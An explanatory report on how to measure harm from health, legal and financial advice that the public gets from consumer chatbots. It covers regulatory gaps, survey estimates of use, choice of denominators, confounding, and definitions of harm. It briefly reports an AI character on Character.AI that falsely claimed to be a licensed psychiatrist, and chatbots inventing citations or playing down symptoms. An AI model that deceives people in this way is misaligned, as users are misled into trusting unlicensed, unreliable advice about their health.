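# Measuring harm from AI advice that the public uses before institutions have evaluated it

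## Why the public uses AI advice before institutions have evaluated it

A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that the public uses directly. People ask it questions they would once have taken to a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, such as whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, whether they can reopen a lawsuit they settled, or where to put a pension. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital patients in China, quotes OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Very little of this advice has gone through institutional evaluation, meaning testing or approval for a stated use by a regulator, professional body, health service or court system. The advice surely harms some people and helps others. Most of the difficulties in measuring how much it harms and helps,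 and whom it harms, are familiar from medicine.

### How a chatbot's answer differs from a search result

A person using a search engine has to pick a page from the results, understand it and decide whether it applies. A chatbot does most of this for them. Chen and colleagues note that it interprets, exercises judgement and often recommends a course of action, which newspapers and search engines do not. *The Mills Review* (2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in consumer finance, adds that a chatbot can combine a person's own information with general knowledge.

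Someone who searches for "chest pain after eating" gets pages about both heartburn and heart attacks. If they instead give a chatbot the same complaint, along with their age, blood pressure and last year's test results, they may get a single recommendation. This is much more useful than the list of pages if it is right, but if it is wrong, the person may never see the other explanation. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that an answer based on a user's health records looks like a precise application of medical knowledge, but its accuracy still depends on how well the user judges and describes the symptoms.

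Chatbots appeal to the public because many cost nothing, work at any hour and spare the user a conversation with another human being (Hutnyan, 2026, *Patient use of AI chatbots*). Many people also had little access to a professional in the first place. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to turn to chatbots for medical advice, and according to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. Others have seen a professional and disliked the answer. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts an insurer's allegation that Graciela Dela Torre went to ChatGPT after her own lawyer reminded her that the release she had signed when settling a disability claim barred her from reopening it.

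Some users also believe that someone has already checked the advice. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if it misled them. The survey covered one age group in one country, but the people who held these beliefs were not knowingly taking the risk of using unevaluated advice.

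### The usual checks on advice, and how chatbots miss them

Societies vet some products by testing them. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first persuade a regulator, usually with trials in patients, that the drug works for a named condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Medical devices, a legal category that includes some software, face similar scrutiny, though it is lighter where the risk is low. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both. A product counts as a device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so its classification depends heavily on what the maker says it is for. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, with a feature for uploading health records, it described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

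European law has much the same rule. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that a general AI tool does not become a medical device merely because it can answer medical questions or because somebody uses it to do so. As a result, according to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, companies disclaim medical advice in their terms of service, while customers seek diagnoses anyway and bear almost all the risk of error.

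Martin and Peile think US law already reaches further than this, because the FDA may infer a product's intended use from its design and from what the maker knows about how customers use it, as well as from advertising. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms, so they argue that diagnosis is part of the intended use if the company has not built the product to stop them. Their point about knowledge is strong, but their point about design is weaker because companies have built in some restraint. Chen and colleagues quote OpenAI guidelines from April 2025, under which its models should give medical information without definitive advice and refer users to professionals. The FDA has not adopted Martin and Peile's argument. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview, and that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with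 an AI component, none of which use generative AI, the kind that composes new text or images.

That may change, but slowly. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The discussion paper proposes ranking software by how far it goes from informing people to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say which functions count as devices. For a general-purpose chatbot, that is the main question. It also notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and key guidance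 years after that.

Law and medicine instead vet the person. A state examines would-be doctors and lawyers, licenses those who pass, and can take the licence away. A chatbot has no licence, so the dispute is over whether its output counts as practising the profession. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes the state's lawsuit against a platform for AI characters, one of which had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and had given an invalid licence number. A California law of October 2025 similarly forbids AI companies to imply that a licensed professional is providing the care. A chatbot that gave the same advice without claiming a licence would probably fall outside both measures, and neither tests whether the advice is good.

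The Dela Torre case concerns the advice more directly, because the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. Kalish calls Illinois's 1917 statute barring corporations from providing legal services the obvious fit, but Nippon Life did not plead it and relies instead on an older act aimed at unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026. Even a win for the insurer would settle who may give legal advice without showing how often the advice is wrong.

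In finance, the authorities vet the firm. UK law requires a business to hold FCA authorisation before it makes personal recommendations based on someone's circumstances, while general guidance mostly needs none. The FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, and a chatbot that knows a user's salary, debts and age can indeed produce something very like a personal recommendation. Mills reports complaints from regulated firms that the rules restrict them from offering similar help. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that he had urged the FCA to consider reviewing the regulatory boundary within three to six months.

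Most of the remaining safeguards are rules that developers build into their own chatbots, often called guardrails, which Chen and colleagues describe as self-imposed substitutes for formal regulation. These rules partly serve the developers' interests, which may not match the patient's. OpenAI's guidelines list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of their aims. In the Chinese study, the chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed medicines but seldom did when it recommended diagnostic tests. Warnings about medicines protect the developer from lawsuits, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

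The pace of new releases makes evaluation harder. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, between late 2025 and July 2026. If a regulator took two years to assess one of them, most people would have stopped using it by the time the assessment was finished.

### What anyone knows about the effects

In April 2024 the writer Carey Goldberg asked what medicine knew about patients who "take AI into their own hands". Almost two and a half years later Hutnyan, who works in psychiatry at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, answered "next to nothing". He says researchers have concentrated on building specialised medical AI and neglected the general chatbots that patients already use. Surveys show that use is common, and other studies have found chatbots inventing citations or playing down symptoms. He says it is still unknown whether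 the information matches what a clinician would provide, how chatbot use changes visits to the doctor, and how it affects people's health. He adds that it could also have benefits, such as helping people understand their own condition and making psychological support readily available.

Hutnyan is close to right about what matters most here, the effect on people who consult a chatbot on their own initiative, but "next to nothing" is slightly too strong. The piece is a short commentary, not a systematic search. Two months before it appeared, Chen and colleagues had reported a randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, though it tested a chatbot that a hospital offered to patients before an appointment, not one used by a person alone at home deciding whether to seek care at all. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter asked on social media and by email for evidence of real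 harm. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, he reports finding collections of individual incidents, very few trials with real patients, and one large study of psychiatric notes in Denmark.

### Rates, relative risk and confounding

Three ideas from the study of disease come up constantly in this subject. The numbers that illustrate them here are invented.

A harm rate is the number of people harmed divided by the number of exposures, where an exposure is one person's use of AI advice for one decision. If 30 people in a city stay at home with a heart attack after a chatbot attributes their pain to indigestion, the harm rate depends on how many people asked about chest pain. It is 1 in 100 if 3,000 people asked, and 1 in 10,000 if 300,000 did. A newspaper that collected the 30 stories could not tell from them which rate was correct.

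Absolute risk is the chance of a bad outcome in a group, and relative risk is that chance divided by the chance in a comparison group. If 2 in 10,000 people were harmed after looking up a symptom on a search engine, and 3 in 10,000 after asking a chatbot, the relative risk would be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which a headline might report as "50% more dangerous". The absolute difference would be 1 in 10,000, which most people would ignore. Across 10 million people asking a chatbot, that would be 1,000 more people harmed, so a risk too small for any user to notice can matter a good deal to a health service.

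Confounding occurs when some third factor affects both who uses the chatbot and who fares badly. Access to a doctor is an obvious candidate, given that people without regular care seem likelier to ask a chatbot. Suppose that 10% of people without a regular doctor have a bad outcome, against 2% of people with one, and that the chatbot makes no difference to anybody:

| Group | No regular doctor | Regular doctor | Total bad outcomes |
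|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chatbot users | 800 people, 80 bad outcomes | 200 people, 4 bad outcomes | 84 |
| 1,000 non-users | 200 people, 20 bad outcomes | 800 people, 16 bad outcomes | 36 |

Chatbot users do more than twice as badly as non-users (84 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.3), even though the chatbot has harmed no one. Confounding can also hide harm. In the Chinese hospital, younger and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot when they had the chance. If such people are healthier to begin with, their average outcomes could look fine even while the advice was hurting some of them. The cleanest remedy is to assign access at random, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the groups differ only by chance. Where that is impossible, researchers have to measure the confounding factors and compare people who are similar on those factors, which they can do only for factors they have thought of and recorded.

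### The chain from use to detection

Harm from advice comes about in steps, and a measurement can go wrong at any of them:

1. Use: a person consults a chatbot about a decision.
2. Advice: the chatbot produces an answer, good or bad.
3. Reliance: the person acts on the answer, or holds back from acting because of it.
4. Outcome: the person's health, legal case or finances turn out better or worse than they otherwise would have.
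5. Detection: somebody notices the outcome, connects it with the advice and records it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that people use AI advice a million times and 4% of the answers are dangerously wrong. That makes 40,000 bad answers. If a quarter of the people who get them act on them, that is 10,000 people, and if a tenth of those come to harm, there are 1,000 victims. If 1% of the victims are recorded, the public record holds ten cases. It would also hold ten cases if there were 20 victims and half of them were recorded.

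A test before release measures the second step, the quality of the advice. Suppose a company halves its chatbot's error rate, from 4% to 2%, which lets the chatbot pass a demanding medical exam. Bad answers fall to 20,000, but if users hear about the exam and rely on the chatbot twice as often, 10,000 people still act on bad advice and 1,000 are still harmed. More people may also benefit, since users rely more on the good answers too. The exam score measures neither effect. An Oxford experiment with 1,298 people found that chatbots that did well on medical scenarios alone did not do as well when people used them. The participants were acting out the scenarios, however, and Reiter doubts that pretend patients behave like real ones, who care more about the answer and have beliefs of their own.

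Even the quality of the advice is hard to determine in advance. The FDA acknowledges that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Test questions written by examiners include the relevant details, but a frightened person may leave out the most important symptom. The agency has suggested a "competency-based assessment" modelled on how physicians are assessed, but physicians are also subject to supervision and public reporting after they pass their exams.

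Drug regulators have long worked to detect and assess harm from medicines after they go on sale, because even a well-run trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. This work, called pharmacovigilance, depends on people reporting what they see. Reiter notes that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but had no comparable requirement for chatbots when he wrote.

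## How many people use AI for health, legal and financial decisions

Calculating a harm rate requires a count of exposures, which are the separate decisions for which people use AI advice. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to stop taking an antibiotic and later asks it whether to contest a rent increase, she has two exposures. Asking how antibiotics work out of curiosity doesn't count as an exposure, because she isn't making a decision.

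Pollsters have mostly counted people who say they have used AI for some purpose, which is easier than counting the decisions they made with it. Companies count users and messages. Both figures give a rough idea of the number of exposures to AI advice, but they depend heavily on what the pollster asked or the company counted.

### Health surveys and their questions

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and asked the chatbot users among them whether they used chatbots "to get medical advice". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of the users, or 20% of all adults, said yes. Four months later Pew gave 3,488 people from the same panel a list of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults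 chose at least one. A quarter used chatbots to figure out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

Chatbot use was growing over those four months, but probably not fast enough to explain the 14-point gap between Pew's two figures. *The tortoise and the hare of care*, by the digital health investment and advisory firm Rock Health, reported some of the fastest growth on record. The share of people who had ever asked a chatbot for health information doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, which is about 1.3 percentage points a month, or 5 points in four months. Most of the gap seems to come from the wording of the questions. Some people who ask a chatbot about a rash evidently don't think of this as getting medical advice, and a list of examples reminds them.

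The period a poll asks about also matters. In a late February poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll in May, 29% said they did so at least monthly. Taken literally, the two results mean that nearly everyone who consults AI about their health in a given year does so every month, which is hard to believe. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and people may overestimate how often they use AI for this.

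Other pollsters asked narrower questions and got smaller numbers. In a Pew poll from October 2025, about 2 in 10 adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, which leaves out people who do so rarely (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*). In July 2026, YouGov asked where people had turned first for health information in the last three months. An AI tool was named by 8%, a search engine by 24% and a healthcare professional by 22%.

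The most confusing figure comes from a poll of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup conducted with West Health in late 2025. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 25% of Americans have used AI for health information or advice, without giving a time window. Swenson and Sanders, covering the same poll for the Associated Press, gave the window as 30 days. Gallup's more detailed results don't fit that window, because they imply that about 40% of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Among those recent users, 58% had asked about physical symptoms. According to West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 23% of all adults had done so in the same period, and 23 ÷ 58 is about 40%. The figures for nutrition and exercise (24% of all adults and 59% of recent users) give nearly the same result.

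The 40% who used AI in the past month cannot outnumber the 25% who have ever used it, so the two figures must come from different questions. The 40% may include people who would have said no to a general question about health but said yes to a list that included diet and exercise. It may also include people who only read the AI summary at the top of a search page, since 55% of users named AI built into web searches as a tool they used. General chatbots such as ChatGPT were named by 61%. If that is a share of the recent users, about a quarter of adults used a general chatbot.

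| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, as reported by Swenson and Sanders | October 2025 | US adults | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | About 20% |
| Gallup, as reported by Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Gallup, calculated from topic figures | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Used AI for health in past 30 days | About 40% |
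| Rock Health | December 2025 | 8,000 | Ever used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
| Pew, as reported by Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 | Use chatbots to get medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for health advice in past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, as reported by Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
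| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 | Turned to AI first in past three months | 8% |

For measuring harm, the most useful number may be the 15% in Pew's June survey who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's February poll found that 16% had done so over the past year. These people had a decision to make, while many others who asked chatbots about health may only have wanted to know what a word on a lab report meant.

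### Whom the pollsters reach

Pew, Gallup and KFF recruit people at random, for instance by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Those who agree to answer further surveys form a probability panel, so called because everyone in the population had a known chance of being invited. Pew's February survey had a response rate of 3%, which is the product of four rates: 12% of those approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 87% of the active members in the sample completed the questionnaire. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the sample and the population.

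An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for money. The pollster fills quotas so that the sample resembles the country in age, sex and region. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included, and people who take online surveys for pay are probably more comfortable with chatbots than people who don't. YouGov runs such a panel. Rock Health says its 8,000 respondents were matched to the Census but doesn't say they were randomly chosen. They all answered in English on their own devices.

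Rock Health's 32% is very close to the results from KFF and Pew, although one would expect non-random samples like Rock Health's to overstate AI use. Differences in question wording seem to matter more than the sampling method. That may not hold for legal or financial questions, where there are fewer random samples to check against.

*Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12,886 questionnaires collected through social media in 21 Arab countries in May 2024. The result is hard to use at all because the survey did not attempt a representative sample. The respondents had a median age of 24, and 40% were studying or working in healthcare. The abstract gives the share using chatbots for healthcare as 26.4%, but that is 2,461 of the 9,337 people who had heard of chatbots, or 19% of all respondents.

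Even a survey with a perfect sample would miss some exposure, because people do not always know that they are using AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% are not sure whether they do. In KFF's February poll, 68% of respondents had used a search engine for health information in the past year. Many of them will have read an answer written by a language model and still truthfully reported that they had never asked a chatbot about their health.

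### Who asks, and why

Young people use chatbots for health far more than old people do. In Pew's June survey, 44% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 17% of those over 65. Results differ on whether use varies with income and education. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and 44% of college graduates, compared with 23% of adults with no more than a high school education. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income or education, and KFF's May poll put regular use at about three in ten across these groups.

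People mostly want a fast answer. In KFF's February poll, 65% of users called this a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost was a major reason for 19% of users, and for 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason for 18% of users, and for 38% of those under 30. Gallup found a wider gap by income, with 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 having turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, against 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Gallup also found that 21% of all recent users had turned to AI because a provider had once dismissed or ignored them.

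OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also emphasises access, reporting that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 of the 24 hours in a day, or 63%, fall outside clinic hours. People are asleep for some of the hours outside clinic time, but they are also at work for much of the time that clinics are open.

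Most users have a doctor and use a chatbot as well, but a smaller group has nobody else to ask. Rock Health found that chatbot users made more use than non-users of every type of care it asked about, in person and online, although both rated their own health about the same. Insurance seems to matter for mental health, where KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it made no difference for physical health. If most users have good access to care, confounding could make chatbots look safer than they are.

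### What users did next

KFF asked users whether they had followed up with a professional after consulting AI. Among those who asked about physical health, 58% had, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. The physical-health users who did not follow up make up about 12% of all US adults. They did not necessarily all replace a doctor with a chatbot, since some questions, such as how to treat a blister, don't require an appointment.

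West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* comes closer to measuring how AI affects decisions. It asked recent users whether they had failed to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese report that 14% said yes, which they project to 14 million adults. That projection fits only the larger of Gallup's two user counts. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so 14% of users is about 9 million people if a quarter of adults are users, and about 15 million if two fifths are. The answers also depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without the chatbot, and the question does not separate those who were right to stay at home from those who were not.

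Rock Health found that 81% of users took at least one step after consulting a chatbot. The most common steps were looking for more information elsewhere (42%), consulting a provider (40%) and trying a new health behaviour (32%), so the 81% includes many people who only kept reading. The 18% who adjusted their medication deserve more attention. They would be nearly 6% of everyone in the sample, though some presumably had a doctor's agreement.

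In the Gallup poll, 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. This figure does not include people who received dangerous advice but thought it was fine.

### Legal disputes

The best survey of AI use for legal problems comes from Britain. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, surveyed 3,287 people with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. It recruited them through Prolific, an opt-in platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot for help with it. That is 16.3% of the people with a dispute, or 7% of the whole sample. The 16.3% figure is the better guide to exposure because the other respondents had no dispute to ask about.

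Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but they were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%). It is unclear from the survey whether using a chatbot discouraged them from seeking that advice, because they were also younger and may have had smaller disputes or less money.

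JUSTICE also invited the 233 users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Many concerned faulty goods, tenancy deposits, dismissals and debts. One person wanted a script for a phone call after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a property they had left months before. Another was checking up on a solicitor who had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Many disputes like these never reach a judge, so even a complete count of AI use in court filings would miss them. The people who agreed to share may have had less sensitive conversations than those who refused.

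Vendors report much higher numbers. *Survey: 65% Use AI Legal Advice, But Accuracy Concerns Remain*, from the transcription company Rev, reports that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes. This is not a credible estimate for the public, because Pew found in early 2026 that only 49% of US adults use chatbots for anything. Gallup's figure for having ever used any AI tool was higher, at about 70%, but for Rev's figure to be right, nearly all of those people would need to have asked a legal question. Rev may have surveyed an unusual group, or counted things like asking what a clause in a phone contract means.

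### Money

The strongest evidence on financial decisions is also British. In a survey commissioned by the FCA for the Mills Review, the firm Yonder questioned more than 5,000 UK consumers with an everyday bank account in April 2026, using quotas for age, region, housing tenure and internet ability. Corporate Adviser's *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice* reports that 5% of respondents had looked for pension advice in the past year, and that 29% of those had used AI. That 29% of advice-seekers is only about 1.5% of all respondents, or roughly 70 people. It is also based on only about 250 advice-seekers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

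The same article gives 34% for people investing in shares and 45% for people seeking debt advice. If the debt figure is right, it matters more than the pension figure, since people in debt are less able to recover from a mistake. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* adds that consumers mostly do not let AI make the decision.

Estimates of how many people in Britain use AI for financial advice vary widely between commercial polls. *Half of UK adults now use AI for financial advice, study finds* reports research for Lloyds Banking Group in which 56% of adults, or 28.8 million people, had used AI for guidance on budgeting, savings, pensions or investments. IFA Magazine's *Over 3 million Brits turn to AI for financial planning advice* reports a poll by the lender Zable that put the share using AI for financial planning at 1 in 10. Both companies sell financial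 products. The poll questions also differed, so someone who asks ChatGPT how to spend less on groceries might count as a user in the first poll but not in the second.

Mills found that only about 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, but the higher figure could still be right, because people use advice they don't trust. In the Gallup poll, only a third of recent health users trusted the accuracy of what AI told them. People may also approve of relying on AI without doing it themselves. Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors* notes that 38% of the young investors and would-be investors in the FCA's July poll thought it acceptable to invest on AI output alone, but this doesn't show how many had done so.

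### What companies count

AI companies can measure use from the messages people send instead of relying on users' memories. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare, that one in four of its more than 800 million weekly users sent such a message each week, and that more than 40 million did so each day.

These counts cover one company's product, and "healthcare" is a broad category. It includes between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, such as comparing plans and disputing bills. It may also include some messages from doctors and nurses at work. However, the counts do not depend on people's memory or on how they define "medical advice."

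These usage figures are easy to misquote. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reported the worldwide daily figure as an American one. Forty million is about 15% of US adults. Pew found that 24% of US adults use a chatbot daily for any purpose, so more than half of those daily users would have to ask about health each day.

OpenAI also reported, from a survey, that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months, nearly double what KFF found for a whole year. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey as one of ChatGPT users, which probably explains the difference. Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, and 60% of that group is 26% of all adults, which is within the range of the other polls.

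### People, conversations and decisions

OpenAI's figures suggest that people who ask about health in a given week do so on an average of 1.4 days. One in four of 800 million users is 200 million people a week. Forty million people a day for seven days makes 280 million person-days, which is 1.4 days for each of the 200 million. If each person has one health conversation on each of those days, there are 280 million conversations a week. OpenAI puts health messages at "billions" a week, and if that means two billion, the average conversation contains about seven messages.

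Decisions are harder. One conversation may involve several decisions or none, and a person may return to the same decision all week. Suppose that half of the conversations each concern one new decision, which gives 140 million. Suppose also that AI advice seriously harms 1,400 people in the week. Both of these numbers are invented, and the harm rate then depends on what one divides by:

| Denominator | Weekly total | People harmed per million |
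|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2 billion | 0.7 |
| Conversations | 280 million | 5 |
| People | 200 million | 7 |
| Decisions | 140 million | 10 |

The highest rate is 14 times the lowest, although both count the same 1,400 victims. A company that wanted to look safe could quote the rate per message and a critic could quote the rate per decision, and both would be correct. The rate per decision is the fairest for comparing a chatbot with a doctor or a search engine, because a chatbot should not look safer for needing seven messages to reach an answer instead of two. The rate per person is more useful to a health service estimating how many patients to expect.

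Any denominator has to come from the same period as the harm. According to Rock Health, the number of people who had ever used a chatbot for health doubled during 2025. If a hospital saw 10 suspected cases of harm in 2024 and 20 in 2025, growth in use alone could explain the increase, without the advice having become more dangerous.

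## What counts as harm, and compared with what

A harm rate also needs a numerator, the number of people harmed. Harm is harder to define than exposure because some people who follow wrong advice would have fared just as badly without it. Hospitals had a similar problem defining harm. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), by Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, cites a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", and sets out standard terms for the World Health Organization (WHO). These terms suit chatbots fairly well because their definition of healthcare includes self-care.

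### Error, hazard, near miss, incident and harm

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. A chatbot that suggests painkillers without asking about other medicines is a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm. If it recommends ibuprofen to this man, it makes an error, which is the use of a wrong plan or a failure to carry out the right one. The recommendation is also an incident, whatever the outcome, because it could lead to unnecessary harm. If a pharmacist asks about his medicines and refuses to sell him the ibuprofen, the incident is a near miss. If he takes it for a week and his stomach bleeds, he has suffered harm. If he takes it for a week and feels fine, it is a no-harm incident.

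Runciman and colleagues define a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient, such as when a nurse connects a bag of blood to the wrong person's line and removes it in time. It is less clear when advice reaches someone, since the man had read the answer before he met the pharmacist. The most useful rule is probably that advice reaches people when they act on it. If it reached them when they read it, the only near misses would be answers that a company's own filters had blocked.

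Harm can also occur without an error. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) distinguishes preventable harm from an adverse reaction, which is unpreventable harm caused by a justified action. If the chatbot had sensibly suggested paracetamol and the man had turned out to be allergic to it, he would have been harmed, but the chatbot would not need fixing.

European regulators have had to define harm for laboratory tests, which, like advice, mostly do harm through the decisions they lead to. RAPS's *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance* reports that a misdiagnosis from a faulty test counts as harm because of the medical decision that follows. Distress is an exception because it can occur without a further decision. Runciman and colleagues include alarm and fear in their definition of suffering, so a chatbot harms a pregnant woman if it makes her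 fear that ordinary cramps mean a miscarriage.

Writers on chatbots often treat hazards and errors as if they were harms. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) scores the dangers to patients from 0 to 10. It gives misinformation an 8, based on studies in which chatbots made things up from 1% to more than 60% of the time. It gives privacy a 9, based on 133 million US health records breached in 2023, mostly through cloud services and vendors' platforms. Moëll and Sand Aronsson offer the scores only as a way to set priorities, and none of this evidence shows how many patients came to harm from a chatbot's advice.

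### Gross and net harm

Gross harm is the number of bad outcomes that AI advice caused, without subtracting those it prevented. Net harm is the number of bad outcomes with AI advice minus the number under the comparator, which is what people would have used or done without the AI.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom. These figures are invented:

| Group | People | Bad outcomes with the chatbot | Bad outcomes without it |
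|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt by the advice | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Spared by the advice | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Bad outcome either way | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine either way | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 | 160 |

Gross harm is 40, and net harm is 140 − 160 = −20, so the chatbot did more good than harm. A reporting system would suggest the opposite, because people don't report strokes they avoided. The 60 strokes avoided would be missing, and the only genuine cases to report would be the 40. Most of those would also go unreported. WHO cites studies in which reporting systems picked up 7–15% of adverse events, which would be between three and six of the 40.

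A randomised trial has the opposite weakness, because it measures net harm but can only set limits on gross harm. If researchers gave the chatbot to one group of 10,000 people and withheld it from a similar group, they would find about 140 bad outcomes in the first and 160 in the second. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain that the average effect of a treatment equals the share of people it harms minus the share it saves. The trial would give the same result whether the chatbot hurt nobody and spared 20 people or hurt 140 and spared 160, so gross harm could be anything from 0 to 140.

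*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the "fraction negatively affected". Researchers can narrow the range by using what they know about the participants. Suppose half of the 10,000 are over 60. Among these older people, bad outcomes rise from 60 without the chatbot to 85 with it, while among younger people they fall from 100 to 55. The totals are still 160 and 140, but the chatbot must have hurt at least 25 of the older people.

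These counts all treat bad outcomes as equal. If the 40 had strokes and the 60 avoided rashes, a net harm of −20 would be misleading. Researchers have to count one kind of outcome at a time or give each kind a weight, and people will disagree about the weights.

### Choosing the comparator

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm mathematically but lets the researcher choose the default action for comparison. A poor choice can make the same advice look deadly or harmless.

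Suppose a man with no regular doctor asks a chatbot about a changing mole, and it tells him the mole is harmless when it is a melanoma. Compared with seeing a doctor, the advice did him serious harm. If he would otherwise have ignored the mole, the advice made no difference, though the chatbot still made an error and failed to give him a benefit he badly needed. If he cancelled an appointment because of the answer, the right comparison would be with seeing the doctor. That seems to apply to the 14% of recent users in the Gallup poll who said they had skipped a visit because of AI.

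For other people the alternative is a website or social media. Reiter thinks that someone who switches from TikTok to a chatbot for health information is probably safer. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that ordinary health websites work poorly for questions about several symptoms at once. Doctors also make mistakes. Moëll and Sand Aronsson mention a four-year-old with a spinal disorder that 17 doctors had failed to diagnose before someone used a chatbot, though they acknowledge that such stories are anecdotes. Comparing a chatbot with perfect care shows how much it could improve but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

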